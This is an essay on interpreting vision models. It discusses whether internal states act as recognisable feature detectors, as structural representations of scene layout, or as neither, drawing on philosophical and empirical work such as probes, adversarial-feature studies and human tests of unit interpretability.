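Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, treat success relevance as a causal claim. They use James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X and no other variable would change Y. Here X is how similar the states are to what they represent, and Y is how successful the system is at the task. They imagine an experimenter who distorts the pattern of joint firing among a rat's place cells after the rat has learned a maze. If the rat exploits the similarity, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

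It is unclear whether the similarity itself causes the rat's success, because an experimenter can change it only by changing the map or the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the map's structure alone can't explain the success, because it determines what the rat does, but whether this succeeds also depends on the maze. In the street example, if somebody doubles the three values to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the later layer wrongly reports that the bollard and the bicycle are more than 3 metres apart. The same doubled values would give correct answers throughout in a street where the objects stand at 4, 8 and 16 metres. We can therefore predict success from how closely the activations match the scene, but not from the activations alone.

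The philosopher Matej Kohár has argued that the structure of the vehicles alone is enough to explain success. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, answer that similarity is a relation between two things, so facts about only one of them can't determine whether it holds. This seems right for explanations of success. But interpretability researchers often want to know why a model gave a particular output, correct or not, and the activations and weights are enough to determine that. The structural account adds most to explanations of why the model is usually right, or why it went wrong on a certain kind of scene.

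Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect greater similarity to help only within a certain range, because a very detailed internal model takes a lot of resources to build and use and may fit accidental details of past experience. A vision model could therefore exploit a rough correspondence with the street, and finding errors of half a metre in it wouldn't refute an explanation based on that correspondence.

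### Why nobody has to recognise the states

The definition does not require that a person be able to say what the value 0.2 means by itself, or that an image generated to maximise it look like anything recognisable. The value contributes to the explanation because it is larger than 0.1 and smaller than 0.4. It could also be spread over hundreds of units, none of which responds to anything that has a name.

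The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues shows how far the two views can differ. Rotating the layer greatly reduced the number of units that matched a concept, but it didn't change the distance between any two activations. If those distances matched some relation among the scenes before the rotation, they still matched it afterwards, and a later layer adjusted to the rotation could use them as before.

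The explanation still has to be in words or equations that somebody understands. A researcher who says that the model uses differences in depth is using a human concept, so a structural explanation can satisfy the weak form of the first view. It drops the strong form, which requires the model to contain states for the categories people use. People need to be able to measure the relation in the scene, but they don't need to see it in a picture of what excites a unit.

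### How researchers look for correspondences

A linear probe is one of the two main tools. The researcher collects images for which somebody has measured the property of interest, such as the distance dᵢ to the object in image i, and records the activation aᵢ that each image produces at some layer. The probe is a list of weights w and an offset b, chosen to make the total squared error as small as possible:

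Σᵢ (w · aᵢ + b − dᵢ)².

The researcher then checks how well w · a + b predicts the distance for images not used to choose the weights. In the street example, where the activation is a single value, w = 20 and b = 0 give the distances exactly. The flat boundary that Kim and colleagues fitted for each concept is also a linear probe, but it sorts activations into two groups. A probe that only separates near from far would show that the activations carry some information about distance. A probe that predicts the distance in metres shows more, because positions along the direction w then preserve the order of the distances and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

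Gurnee and Tegmark used probes in this way on language models. According to Williams, the activity produced by prompts about historical events was ordered along a certain direction by when the events happened. Places showed a similar pattern. These are structural correspondences, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model's later layers use the same direction.

Representational similarity analysis compares whole sets of relations without fitting any weights. It comes from neuroscience, and Mamak and Miłkowski describe it in two steps. First, the researcher records the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher correlates the two patterns across the recorded units and subtracts the result from 1, so that identical patterns score 0 and uncorrelated ones score 1:

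dissimilarity(i, j) = 1 − correlation(aᵢ, aⱼ).

These scores fill a table with a row and a column for each stimulus. The second step is to compare this table with another, which might come from a different brain, a different network or measurements of the stimuli themselves.

A single value per object has no pattern to correlate, so the street example has to use plain differences between values. For bollard and bicycle, bollard and car, and bicycle and car, the internal differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The corresponding gaps in the street are 2, 6 and 4 metres, which are proportional to the internal differences, so the correlation is 1. With internal values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the differences would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the correlation would fall to about 0.87. But the table records only the distances between states, not the direction of the scale, so values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which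 decrease from near to far, would also give a correlation of 1.

Mamak and Miłkowski note that each entry is a single number, so the tables also leave out how an object's parts fit together and lie in space. This is a serious gap for a claim about the layout of a scene, unless the researcher uses the objects or positions within a scene as the table's items. The method has been most informative about categories. In the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects, animate things produce patterns that are similar to one another and different from those for inanimate things, and the tables for humans and macaques overlap substantially.

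Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network exactly, so similarity analysis avoids a common complaint from neuroscience, that a brain scanner averages over many neurons and may not record the units the brain computes with. Researchers still have to choose a measure of dissimilarity, which may not reflect anything a later layer computes. The analysis also treats all units alike, so other differences between the images may hide a depth signal that occupies only one direction. A probe would probably find that signal, but it is also more likely to find one that the model ignores. Neither method tests exploitation. For this reason, Mamak and Miłkowski call similarity analysis an incomplete account of representation and recommend studying the downstream processes.

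### Whether detectors are structural representations too

Morgan (2013) argues in *Representations gone mental* that structural representations and detectors are the same thing. He was answering Ramsey, who asked in a 2007 book what job a state must do to count as a representation. Ramsey thought that internal models do such a job because they stand in for something outside, while detectors, which he called receptors, merely pass on a signal. If Morgan is right, the layout explanation of the label "car" is a more elaborate version of the wheel explanation.

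The usual example of structural correspondence in what looks like a plain detector is a thermostat, in which a strip of two metals bends with the temperature and switches the heating on or off. The strip's possible shapes map onto possible temperatures, with more similar shapes for more similar temperatures, and the thermostat seems to work because of this mapping. Artiga shows that even a cell with only two states can meet a loose definition of structural correspondence. Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The relation "50 times faster" between the cell's states then maps onto the relation "20,000 times higher" between the sounds, and the cricket escapes because the states line up with the sounds.

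Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the order of the strip's shapes makes no difference to how the thermostat works. If the strip's shape at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 degrees than to its shape at 34, the thermostat would work as well as before, as long as each temperature still produced its own shape and each shape still set the heating correctly. By contrast, a map with its places in the wrong order would be useless.

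The street example shows both how this test works and how it can mislead. If we swap the values for the bicycle and the car, the three objects have 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The layer that warns about objects within 3 metres still gives three correct answers, since only the bollard is below 0.15, but the layer that computes differences gets two of the three pairs wrong. If we instead swap the bollard and the bicycle, the warning layer fails too, because the bollard's value is now above the threshold. A drop in performance after scrambling is therefore not enough to show that a model uses relations. The scrambling has to damage the relations while leaving each state good enough for any later step that reads it by itself. Artiga asks for this kind of evidence from philosophers who have claimed that neural networks share a structure with their task.

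The second difference that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose is in what controls the process. They compare a person who finds her way through a city by reacting to familiar landmarks with one who follows satellite navigation. The landmarks control the first person's route, while the second person's route depends partly on what happens inside the device. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that structural representations give a system this kind of internal control and let it plan for situations that don't exist yet.

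This requirement would exclude many vision models. In an ordinary classifier, every state of every layer is a response to the current image, even where a later layer subtracts one depth from another. Image generators come closer to meeting it, because they work with no scene in front of them. Mamak and Miłkowski relax the requirement. They start from Gładziejewski's four conditions: the vehicle is structurally similar to its target, the similarity guides action, it can do so when the vehicle is cut off from the target, and the system can detect errors. They reject the strong form of the third condition, arguing that a state can represent something while perception keeps it tied to that thing. Their version seems better for explaining a vision model's output, since a layer that compares two depths uses the relation between them whether or not an image is driving it.

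Artiga thinks the two sides have been talking past each other because "using a correspondence" has several meanings. He distinguishes five definitions, each stricter than the one before.

| What the definition adds | Artiga's example |
|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system succeeds by using its individual states | A cricket's cell for bat ultrasound |
| The system also uses the relations between the states | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
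| Some component is sensitive to those relations | Neurons that respond when two others fire in step |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the states | An insect comparing a remembered view with the present one |
| The system can use the states when current input isn't driving them | A rat's place cells firing in sequence before a run |

Artiga thinks critics such as Morgan, Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro, and Marco Facchin are probably right about the loosest definition. The cricket's cell doesn't meet the next definition. If a drug made the cell fire 100 times faster when on, but it still switched on for the same sounds, the cricket would escape as often as before. The map-like layout of the primary visual cortex may not meet this definition either, since on one hypothesis it only saves wiring. If so, moving the cells while keeping their connections would change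 nothing. Similarly, the grid in which a researcher's diagram arranges a vision model's patches may play no part in the computation.

The third definition, which follows Shea, fits the street example best because a layer that computes differences is sensitive to a relation between states. Artiga illustrates it with a hypothesis about how the brain groups properties into objects. Neurons for "yellow" and "round" would fire in step when one object is both, and other neurons would detect the timing. In an experiment on a macaque, two cells fired in step when a single bar crossed the areas they respond to, but not when two bars did. The role of such synchronized firing is still uncertain.

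Artiga doubts that any of the five definitions supports the larger claim that something is a clear case of representation because it exploits a structural correspondence. The loose definitions also cover detectors or pairs of linked detectors. Under the strict ones, the added conditions may be what makes a case clear. A rat that plans a route in advance is an impressive case because it can plan, and the correspondence may be incidental to that. The added conditions also don't always occur together in nature. A body clock, for instance, can keep time for days without daylight, so even a detector can work without current input.

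These doubts matter more for a theory of representation than for explaining a vision model's output. Artiga accepts that structural correspondences can be causally relevant to success. If scrambling the relations among depth values makes a model misjudge gaps, the correspondence helps to explain its judgements, whether or not philosophers call it a paradigm case of representation. Because of these doubts, though, researchers still need to say which kind of use their evidence supports.

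### Several correspondences at once

So far each set of states has matched one relation in the scene. Mamak and Miłkowski argue that biological systems usually exploit several correspondences for the same set of states. One pattern of activity in the visual cortex might represent a certain shape for one stream of processing and a certain motion for another. In the street example, one later layer might use only the order of the three values to work out which object blocks the view of another, while a second uses their ratios to correct for apparent size. The content of the value 0.2 would then depend on which later process uses it.

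Their formal tool is the infomorphism, a notion from the logicians Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman. It connects two ways of classifying things. Suppose that scenes are "near" or "far" and that activations are "low" or "high". One function pairs the types, "near" with "low" and "far" with "high". Another leads from each activation b back to the scene g(b) that produced it. The pair of functions is an infomorphism if, for every activation b and every type a of scene,

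g(b) is of type a ↔ b is of the type paired with a.

Since real systems are only roughly accurate, Mamak and Miłkowski also allow types with blurred boundaries and a match that holds in only some cases. Even an on–off wheel detector satisfies the basic definition, with "wheel" paired with "on". The formalism therefore doesn't distinguish structural representations from detectors, so Mamak and Miłkowski's conditions on how the system uses the match have to do so.

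The most demanding of these is error detection. A system with several correspondences can compare them and detect when they disagree, which gives it an indirect way to check whether its states are accurate. Harding required only that a state could be wrong, but Mamak and Miłkowski require that the system itself can detect the error. They are prepared to say that the "bug detectors" of frogs may represent nothing, because frogs don't seem to notice when they have swallowed a dummy. By that standard, many states in an image classifier wouldn't count as representations either, because no later step checks them against anything. A 3D reconstruction model has more to compare, since camera positions and distances together determine where the surface points lie, but agreement among its outputs doesn't show that the model itself compares them.

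### From language models to images

Williams asks whether the account could apply to language models that receive only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model is like an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two castaways. The octopus could learn which signals tend to follow which, but it could not connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

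Structural correspondence may seem to be enough, because a model's states might share the structure of the world even if the model has no direct contact with it. Abdou and colleagues, for example, found a modest but significant match between language models' activations for colour words and the similarities among the colours themselves. Williams points out that this match may be a by-product of the model exploiting a different correspondence, with patterns of word use. Those patterns correspond to the colours because people use words for similar colours in similar ways.

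Williams cites a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as evidence for causal sensitivity. When a language model answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers add a particular vector to the activation. The researchers extracted this vector and added it while the model was processing other countries, which pushed the model's output towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the result still suggests that the offset between two activations can affect later processing, as the structural account requires.

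Success relevance is harder to establish, because it depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but most people went on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" would be a false answer but still the most likely next word. Williams proposes to decide whether success means truth or probability by looking at the training that produced the model's dispositions. Training on next-word prediction rewards probable text, but later training on human ratings rewards answers partly for being true, so it gives the model a task that concerns the world.

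A model trained only to predict words might still use a correspondence with the world as an intermediate step. Williams suggests testing this by adjusting the activations in two ways, once to match the facts better and once to match word statistics better. These sometimes differ, since "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. Whichever adjustment improves performance more shows which correspondence the model uses. Chen and colleagues came close to this test when they pushed activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates. The models became worse at naming the city's country. But the models had learned only to predict text, and the researchers scored their answers for truth. They also didn't test the rival correspondence with word statistics.

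Some of these obstacles disappear when the input is an image. Light from a street produces a photograph of it, so a vision model's states depend on the street without any words in between, and the octopus argument does not apply. The standard of success can also be simpler. If a model learned to estimate depth from laser measurements, its training rewarded agreement with the street itself, so we don't need to ask whether it was really learning about language.

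In many photographs, objects farther away on the ground also appear higher in the picture, so states that track height in the picture will roughly match distance in the street. A vision model with such states is the counterpart of a language model that tracks word use. Training history doesn't always help to decide whether the states represent height or distance, since an encoder that learned by filling in hidden patches of photographs was rewarded for plausible pictures, much as a language model is rewarded for plausible text. Classifiers fall in between, because their training rewards agreement with labels that people chose by looking at the pictures.

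Williams's test applies here almost unchanged. It needs photographs in which an object's height in the frame is a poor guide to its distance, such as one of a lamp hanging close to the camera near the top. A researcher could move the model's internal values towards the measured distances in one trial and towards the distances predicted from height alone in another. If the model exploits a correspondence with the scene, the first change should improve its depth estimates more than the second.

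## The view that the states behind outputs may be neither

A state that tracks height in the picture matches something people can see and measure, even though it does not match distance in the street. On the third view, a model may get its outputs right through states that match no feature people recognise, and whose relations to one another match no relation in the scene that the model uses.

The argument for this view starts with gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction reduces the error in its outputs. If a pattern in the pixels helps to predict the label "car", training tends to strengthen the model's response to it, whether or not the pattern has a name or carries any information about the layout of the street. High accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to expect wheel detectors or an internal layout. But the view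 matters only if real photographs contain useful patterns that have no name and carry no information about layout, and models rely on them.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a model fail. In the best-known case, Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but a classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. For several years researchers mostly regarded such errors as aberrations caused by chance fluctuations in the training data or by the odd geometry of very high-dimensional spaces. That view did not explain why images made to fool one model often fooled others too, and even made them give the same wrong label.

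Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models respond to the faint patterns because the patterns are useful. They define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

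E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images x. The feature is also robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst possible change δ to each image, from a permitted set such as all changes too small to see:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose f is always 1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 90% of photographs. The first average is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so f predicts the label well. If a faint change to the pixels can always give f the wrong sign, the second average is −1, and f is useful but not robust. A large wheel in the foreground is a more robust cue, because no faint change can remove it. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

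To show that real photographs contain useful but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help a network predict the labels. For each photograph, they picked a new label at random and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that label. A picture of a car might now be labeled "dog", which would look like a mistake to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures, and it classified ordinary, correctly labeled photographs with good accuracy. It could hardly have learned this from ears and tails, because they had almost no relation to the labels in its training set. In another version, they gave each class a fixed wrong label, so that the visible features were associated with the wrong label. A network could still learn from the faint patterns in the altered pixels.

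They also tried the reverse, rebuilding the training pictures so that only the features used by a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes would be informative. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures was much harder to fool. So it seems that ordinary classifiers are easy to fool partly because using fragile patterns helps them classify their training pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), whose title disputes this interpretation, describes the fragile patterns as noise-like and meaningless to people, and robust features as having distinguishable edges and meaningful combinations of colours.

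Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention some that Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network can't learn to classify anything. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. A researcher who finds an invisible pattern that changes an output therefore still has to show that the pattern predicts something in unaltered photographs. The experiments, which concern labels, show that a classifier can succeed without features people recognise, but they did not test whether the invisible patterns vary with the layout of the scene.

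### Human concepts, other concepts and single units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) examines a view he finds widespread in machine learning, that because networks do tasks people do using concepts, they must have developed the same concepts and stored them in their units. He divides this view into three assumptions and finds weaker evidence for each successive one.

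He accepts the assumption that networks work well. A classifier's task is to estimate the probability of each label given the pixels, and he thinks networks often come close to the best possible predictor. He bases this on their practical record, since standard learning theory gives no guarantee for models this flexible. He allows for exceptions, such as a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

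Freiesleben finds evidence both for and against the view that networks learn human concepts, by which he means concepts that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. A network that has to tell sweaters from shoes could use the shape that defines each class, or other cues people use, such as shoelaces. It could also use reliable cues that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters, or accidents of the data set, such as a background colour. Engineers can reuse much of a trained network for a related task, so it can't have learned only accidents. TCAV results suggest that some of what it learned matches human concepts. Adversarial examples suggest that some does not, and Freiesleben also cites findings that networks rely more on texture than on shape. He speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

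Even if the panda's fur has a texture that the network associates with gibbons, the animal's shape should have outweighed it. So a network could have learned both a human concept and a non-human one, and still give them weights that no person would.

The remaining assumption, that single units represent human concepts, has the least support. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. The second condition is close to Harding's requirement of use.

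Freiesleben judges Network Dissection by both. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues display have overlap scores of only about 0.3, and in ResNet, the network with the best results, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off of 0.04. Only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane". When a follow-up study from Bau's group removed units, the effect on overall accuracy was small. Accuracy on a single class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to airplane recognition, but he cites no experiment that removed them all. He also describes how Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that controls how strongly units favour particular classes. Discouraging this selectivity could improve accuracy, and enforcing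 it reduced accuracy.

The low overlap scores are weaker evidence against human concepts than they seem. A unit that fired at the hub of every wheel and nowhere else would detect wheels perfectly, but it would score low because it covered only a little of the area labelled "wheel". The ablation results are harder to dismiss, but they count against single units, whereas Olah and colleagues make their claim about directions. Freiesleben leaves open the possibility that networks store human concepts across many units. He therefore concludes that human and non-human concepts probably both contribute to outputs, and that the unit-by-unit search for the human ones has relied on weak evidence.

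### Whether content has a place in the network

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, goes further and doubts that local parts of a network have stable contents at all. He is concerned with how a scientific model represents its target, the system it is about. Such models differ in how much of them has an interpretation. In a simple regression, nearly every variable stands for some measured aspect of the target. Physicists have also modelled fluids with points that move in discrete steps on a grid. The overall pattern of flow represents the fluid, but the grid does not represent the structure of real water. Duede calls models like the regression fine-grained and models like the grid highly idealised.

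He accepts that a network as a whole represents its target, because its inputs and outputs stand for things in the world. But he finds no good reason to believe that its units, layers and weights represent the target in a fine-grained way. His doubt applies to both a wheel detector and an internal layout of the street, because both explanations match parts of the network to parts or relations of the scene.

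One common argument for fine-grained content is that each layer builds more abstract concepts out of the simpler ones before it. Duede replies that the mathematics establishes only that each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before, and that whether those numbers stand for concepts is the question in dispute. He compares the process to photographing a painting of an orchard. The photograph represents the painting and preserves some information about the orchard, but showing that it also represents the orchard takes a further argument.

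Another argument is that the contents exist but are distributed over many units. On the strongest reading of "distributed", every weight takes part in representing every content, so only the entire function represents any of them. Duede compares this to a Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. Changing the signal at any point alters the whole transform. If networks are like this, adding one training image, changing the learning rate or repeating the training would also change what a single unit responds to. A label such as "wheel" would therefore describe the unit only as it turned out in one training run.

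This reading seems too strong for a trained vision model. Changing a weight in a late layer doesn't change the activations in earlier layers, and a change that affects everything may still affect one thing far more than the rest. In the ablation results that Freiesleben cites, for example, removing a unit harmed accuracy on some classes much more than overall accuracy. Curve detectors also recur in several networks, so at least some contents in early layers reappear after a new training run. Duede's argument is better read as a demand that researchers who attribute a certain content to part of a network give evidence beyond the network's design or accuracy.

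### Artefacts that carry information

If models do rely on patterns that people can't see, those patterns might be properties of the world or artefacts of the way networks process images. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the difference matters for science, and that machine learning needs a theory of artefacts to tell the two apart.

The riddle in his title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", yet only the second seems a sensible prediction. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice properties that were useful to track. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting the properties people notice, but doesn't show that other properties are useless for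 prediction, and networks may have found some useful ones.

He proposes instead that some of the patterns are like lens flares, or like the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear when a finite sum of smooth waves approximates a sharp edge. Light scattering inside the camera causes a lens flare. The flare is not an object in the scene, but a viewer can still infer from it that a bright light is nearby. An artefact can be useful for prediction, although scientists usually treat it as an obstacle to theory.

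An artefact can explain a model's output as well as any other cause can. If a flare-like pattern raised the score for "car", an explanation that left it out would be wrong. But whether a pattern is an artefact affects how widely the explanation applies. A pattern that depends on the camera or on the network's design may disappear when either changes, while a regularity in how cars look should remain.

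*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) further divides fragile patterns into those entangled with robust features and those that are artefacts of the data set, independent of robust features. The entangled patterns may look like noise when an adversarial change isolates them but still belong to something people would recognise in the whole image. The data-set artefacts are not quite the same as Buckner's artefacts, since he is mainly concerned with what deep learning itself adds.

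Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, turns from the patterns to the states that respond to them. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some other task. For example, a state might play the role of the concept "dog" in sorting photographs but lack the links to "leg" and "fur" that let a person reason about an unusual dog. The title alludes to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people. Researchers already worry about networks that succeed through cues that don't generalise. Boge adds the worry that a network may succeed through features that generalise well but for which nobody has a concept yet.

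### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single image, because photographs make it hard to see what a network's states have in common with its output. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and computes the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel position produces the image. Each unit in the network also has a value at every position, so researchers can view all of its activations as an image too.

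One of their networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. The program varied the parents' weights and occasionally added units and connections. The process had no fixed target. Left–right symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, well before anything that looked like a face.

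Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same design from random weights to reproduce the skull, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two networks' pictures look identical. Inside the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patterns, and the picture becomes symmetric only in the output, after twelve layers.

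In the clearest comparison, the researchers varied one weight at a time, kept the others fixed and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull appear to wink, while the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and nearly always breaks its symmetry. The finished picture doesn't show whether the same part of a network produces both halves of the skull or different parts do. Changing a shared part alters both halves together, while changing a part that produces only one half can spoil that half and leave the other intact.

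A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side without affecting the rest of the image, whereas in the trained network a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation, because these networks split information about one thing into disconnected pieces and mix up things that should vary independently. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, which the evolved networks come close to.

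The trained network might be just as orderly along directions that don't line up with its units. To check, the researchers redrew its activations along the directions in which they vary most, which made them look only slightly more organised. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the units line up. The contrast between the networks remained in this test, and also when they trained networks with a more standard kind of unit.

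The trained skull network is probably the best example of success through disorganised states, but it has limits. People chose the evolved skull's ancestors because they liked the pictures, so it isn't surprising that its weights control things people care about. There is also no scene behind the drawing, and the symmetry missing from the trained network's internal states is a relation within the picture. A model that had to judge distances from thousands of photographs might gain more from organised states.

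Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, and say that large models may have them. They do not claim that all gradient descent must produce them, or that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks. When earlier researchers gave Picbreeder's algorithm a fixed image to reproduce, it also produced bloated networks, so the fixed target may matter more than the method. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more data would unify the fractured representations, and call for further study.

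Beyond the small networks, Kumar and colleagues draw some of their evidence from other researchers' studies of the internals of language models and similar networks. One network trained on moves from the board game Othello keeps track of the board with many narrow rules about particular squares, where a person would apply the general rules of the game. Language models that do arithmetic often combine rules of thumb, some of which apply only within a certain range of numbers. For image generators, the evidence is behavioural. In March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but repeatedly failed to draw an ape's hand with one. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the model has separate procedures for the two hands, but it might have one procedure that strong associations with normal ape hands override. Nobody can tell from the pictures which explanation is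 right, as the skulls demonstrate.

### Whether "neither" only means "not yet described"

Defenders of the other two views can object that all this describes the state of research, not the models. High-low frequency detectors puzzled Olah and colleagues until they found a description for them. People may also be able to make sense of some adversarial patterns. Buckner reports a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at images that seem like nonsense but that classifiers label confidently. When asked to guess the machine's label, people did better than chance on most of the images.

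Freiesleben's definition further strengthens the objection. It counts a concept as human as soon as one person can use it and communicate about it, so describing a non-human concept makes it human, much as "smartphone" became a human concept within the last century. The same applies to layout, because someone may yet find a relation in the scene that a seemingly disorganised set of states matches.

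But describing a pattern need not make it recognisable. Suppose someone published a formula for a faint pattern that predicts the label "car". People could use the formula to predict the model's outputs, which would satisfy the weak form of the first view. They still wouldn't see the pattern in a photograph, and the model wouldn't contain a state for a category that people already used, so the strong form would remain false of that state. Researchers can look at every unit's response to every input in the trained skull network, so a lack of description isn't the problem there either. A better way of grouping its activations may exist, but the random changes to its weights make this less likely.

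Duede's point about evidence applies here as well. The claim that the model must contain human-like content, only too complicated to have been found, needs as much support as any other. Proponents of the third view are also not justified in being certain that nobody will ever find such content. Their view is more defensible as a claim about a particular state and output, which researchers can then test.

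For a model that estimates depth, researchers could look for faint changes to a photograph that shift the estimated distances while the visible objects and the real layout stay the same. Such a shift would show that the model responds to something other than the features people see. They would then need to check whether the same pattern predicts distance in unaltered photographs. If it does, it may help to explain why the model is usually right. If it doesn't, it explains some of the model's errors but not its success.

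## Whether the features that models use match human ones

A model's features can match human ones in that people can recognise them or in that human vision relies on them. Anyone can recognise a watermark in the corner of a photograph, but people don't use it to tell that the animal in the picture is a dog. The visual cortex also probably relies on many properties of an image that nobody could describe. The view that explanations need recognisable features requires only the first kind of match, so a model could meet that requirement and still work quite differently from human vision.

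### Asking people what a unit responds to

Researchers have usually tested recognition with a forced choice. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test on 767 units from nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw images that excite a unit strongly and others that excite it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. Larger models and training sets did not improve accuracy, although the models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights and the training sets from one million to 400 million images. Participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old.

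The 80% figure comes from an easy version of the task, where the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, people did much worse, and their accuracy fell almost to chance when the examples were generated images. People had learned what activates a unit most, but they couldn't reliably predict its response to more ordinary pictures, which make up most of what a model processes.

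People can also beat chance in the forced choice without knowing what a unit detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on two of the same models, but replaced the strongly exciting examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The weakly exciting examples had helped them. If these examples make it obvious that a unit doesn't detect corn, a participant can rule out a new photograph of corn.

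The size of this advantage differs between models, so it can distort comparisons. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. Subtracting the whole baseline may be too strict, because knowing what a unit ignores is still a kind of knowledge about it. But an explanation of the label "car" must include what the unit responds to.

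### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong answer to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers, two of which had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data for reuse across many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions.

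The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's final internal state, to avoid units that respond to several unrelated things. For each of 559 photographs, they picked the three SAE directions that contributed most to a classifier's prediction. These directions are more relevant to explaining outputs than a random sample of units. Participants learned about each direction from a generated image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where in each photograph it responds.

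In the pointing task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the direction to respond. Let p be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the one they clicked, and p_μ the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value. The localizability score is

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise.

If the average value exceeds the values of 70% of the pixels, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 94% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9, and a click on one with a higher value than only 35% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with exactly the average value scores 0.5, whether the direction responds to one small spot or to half the picture.

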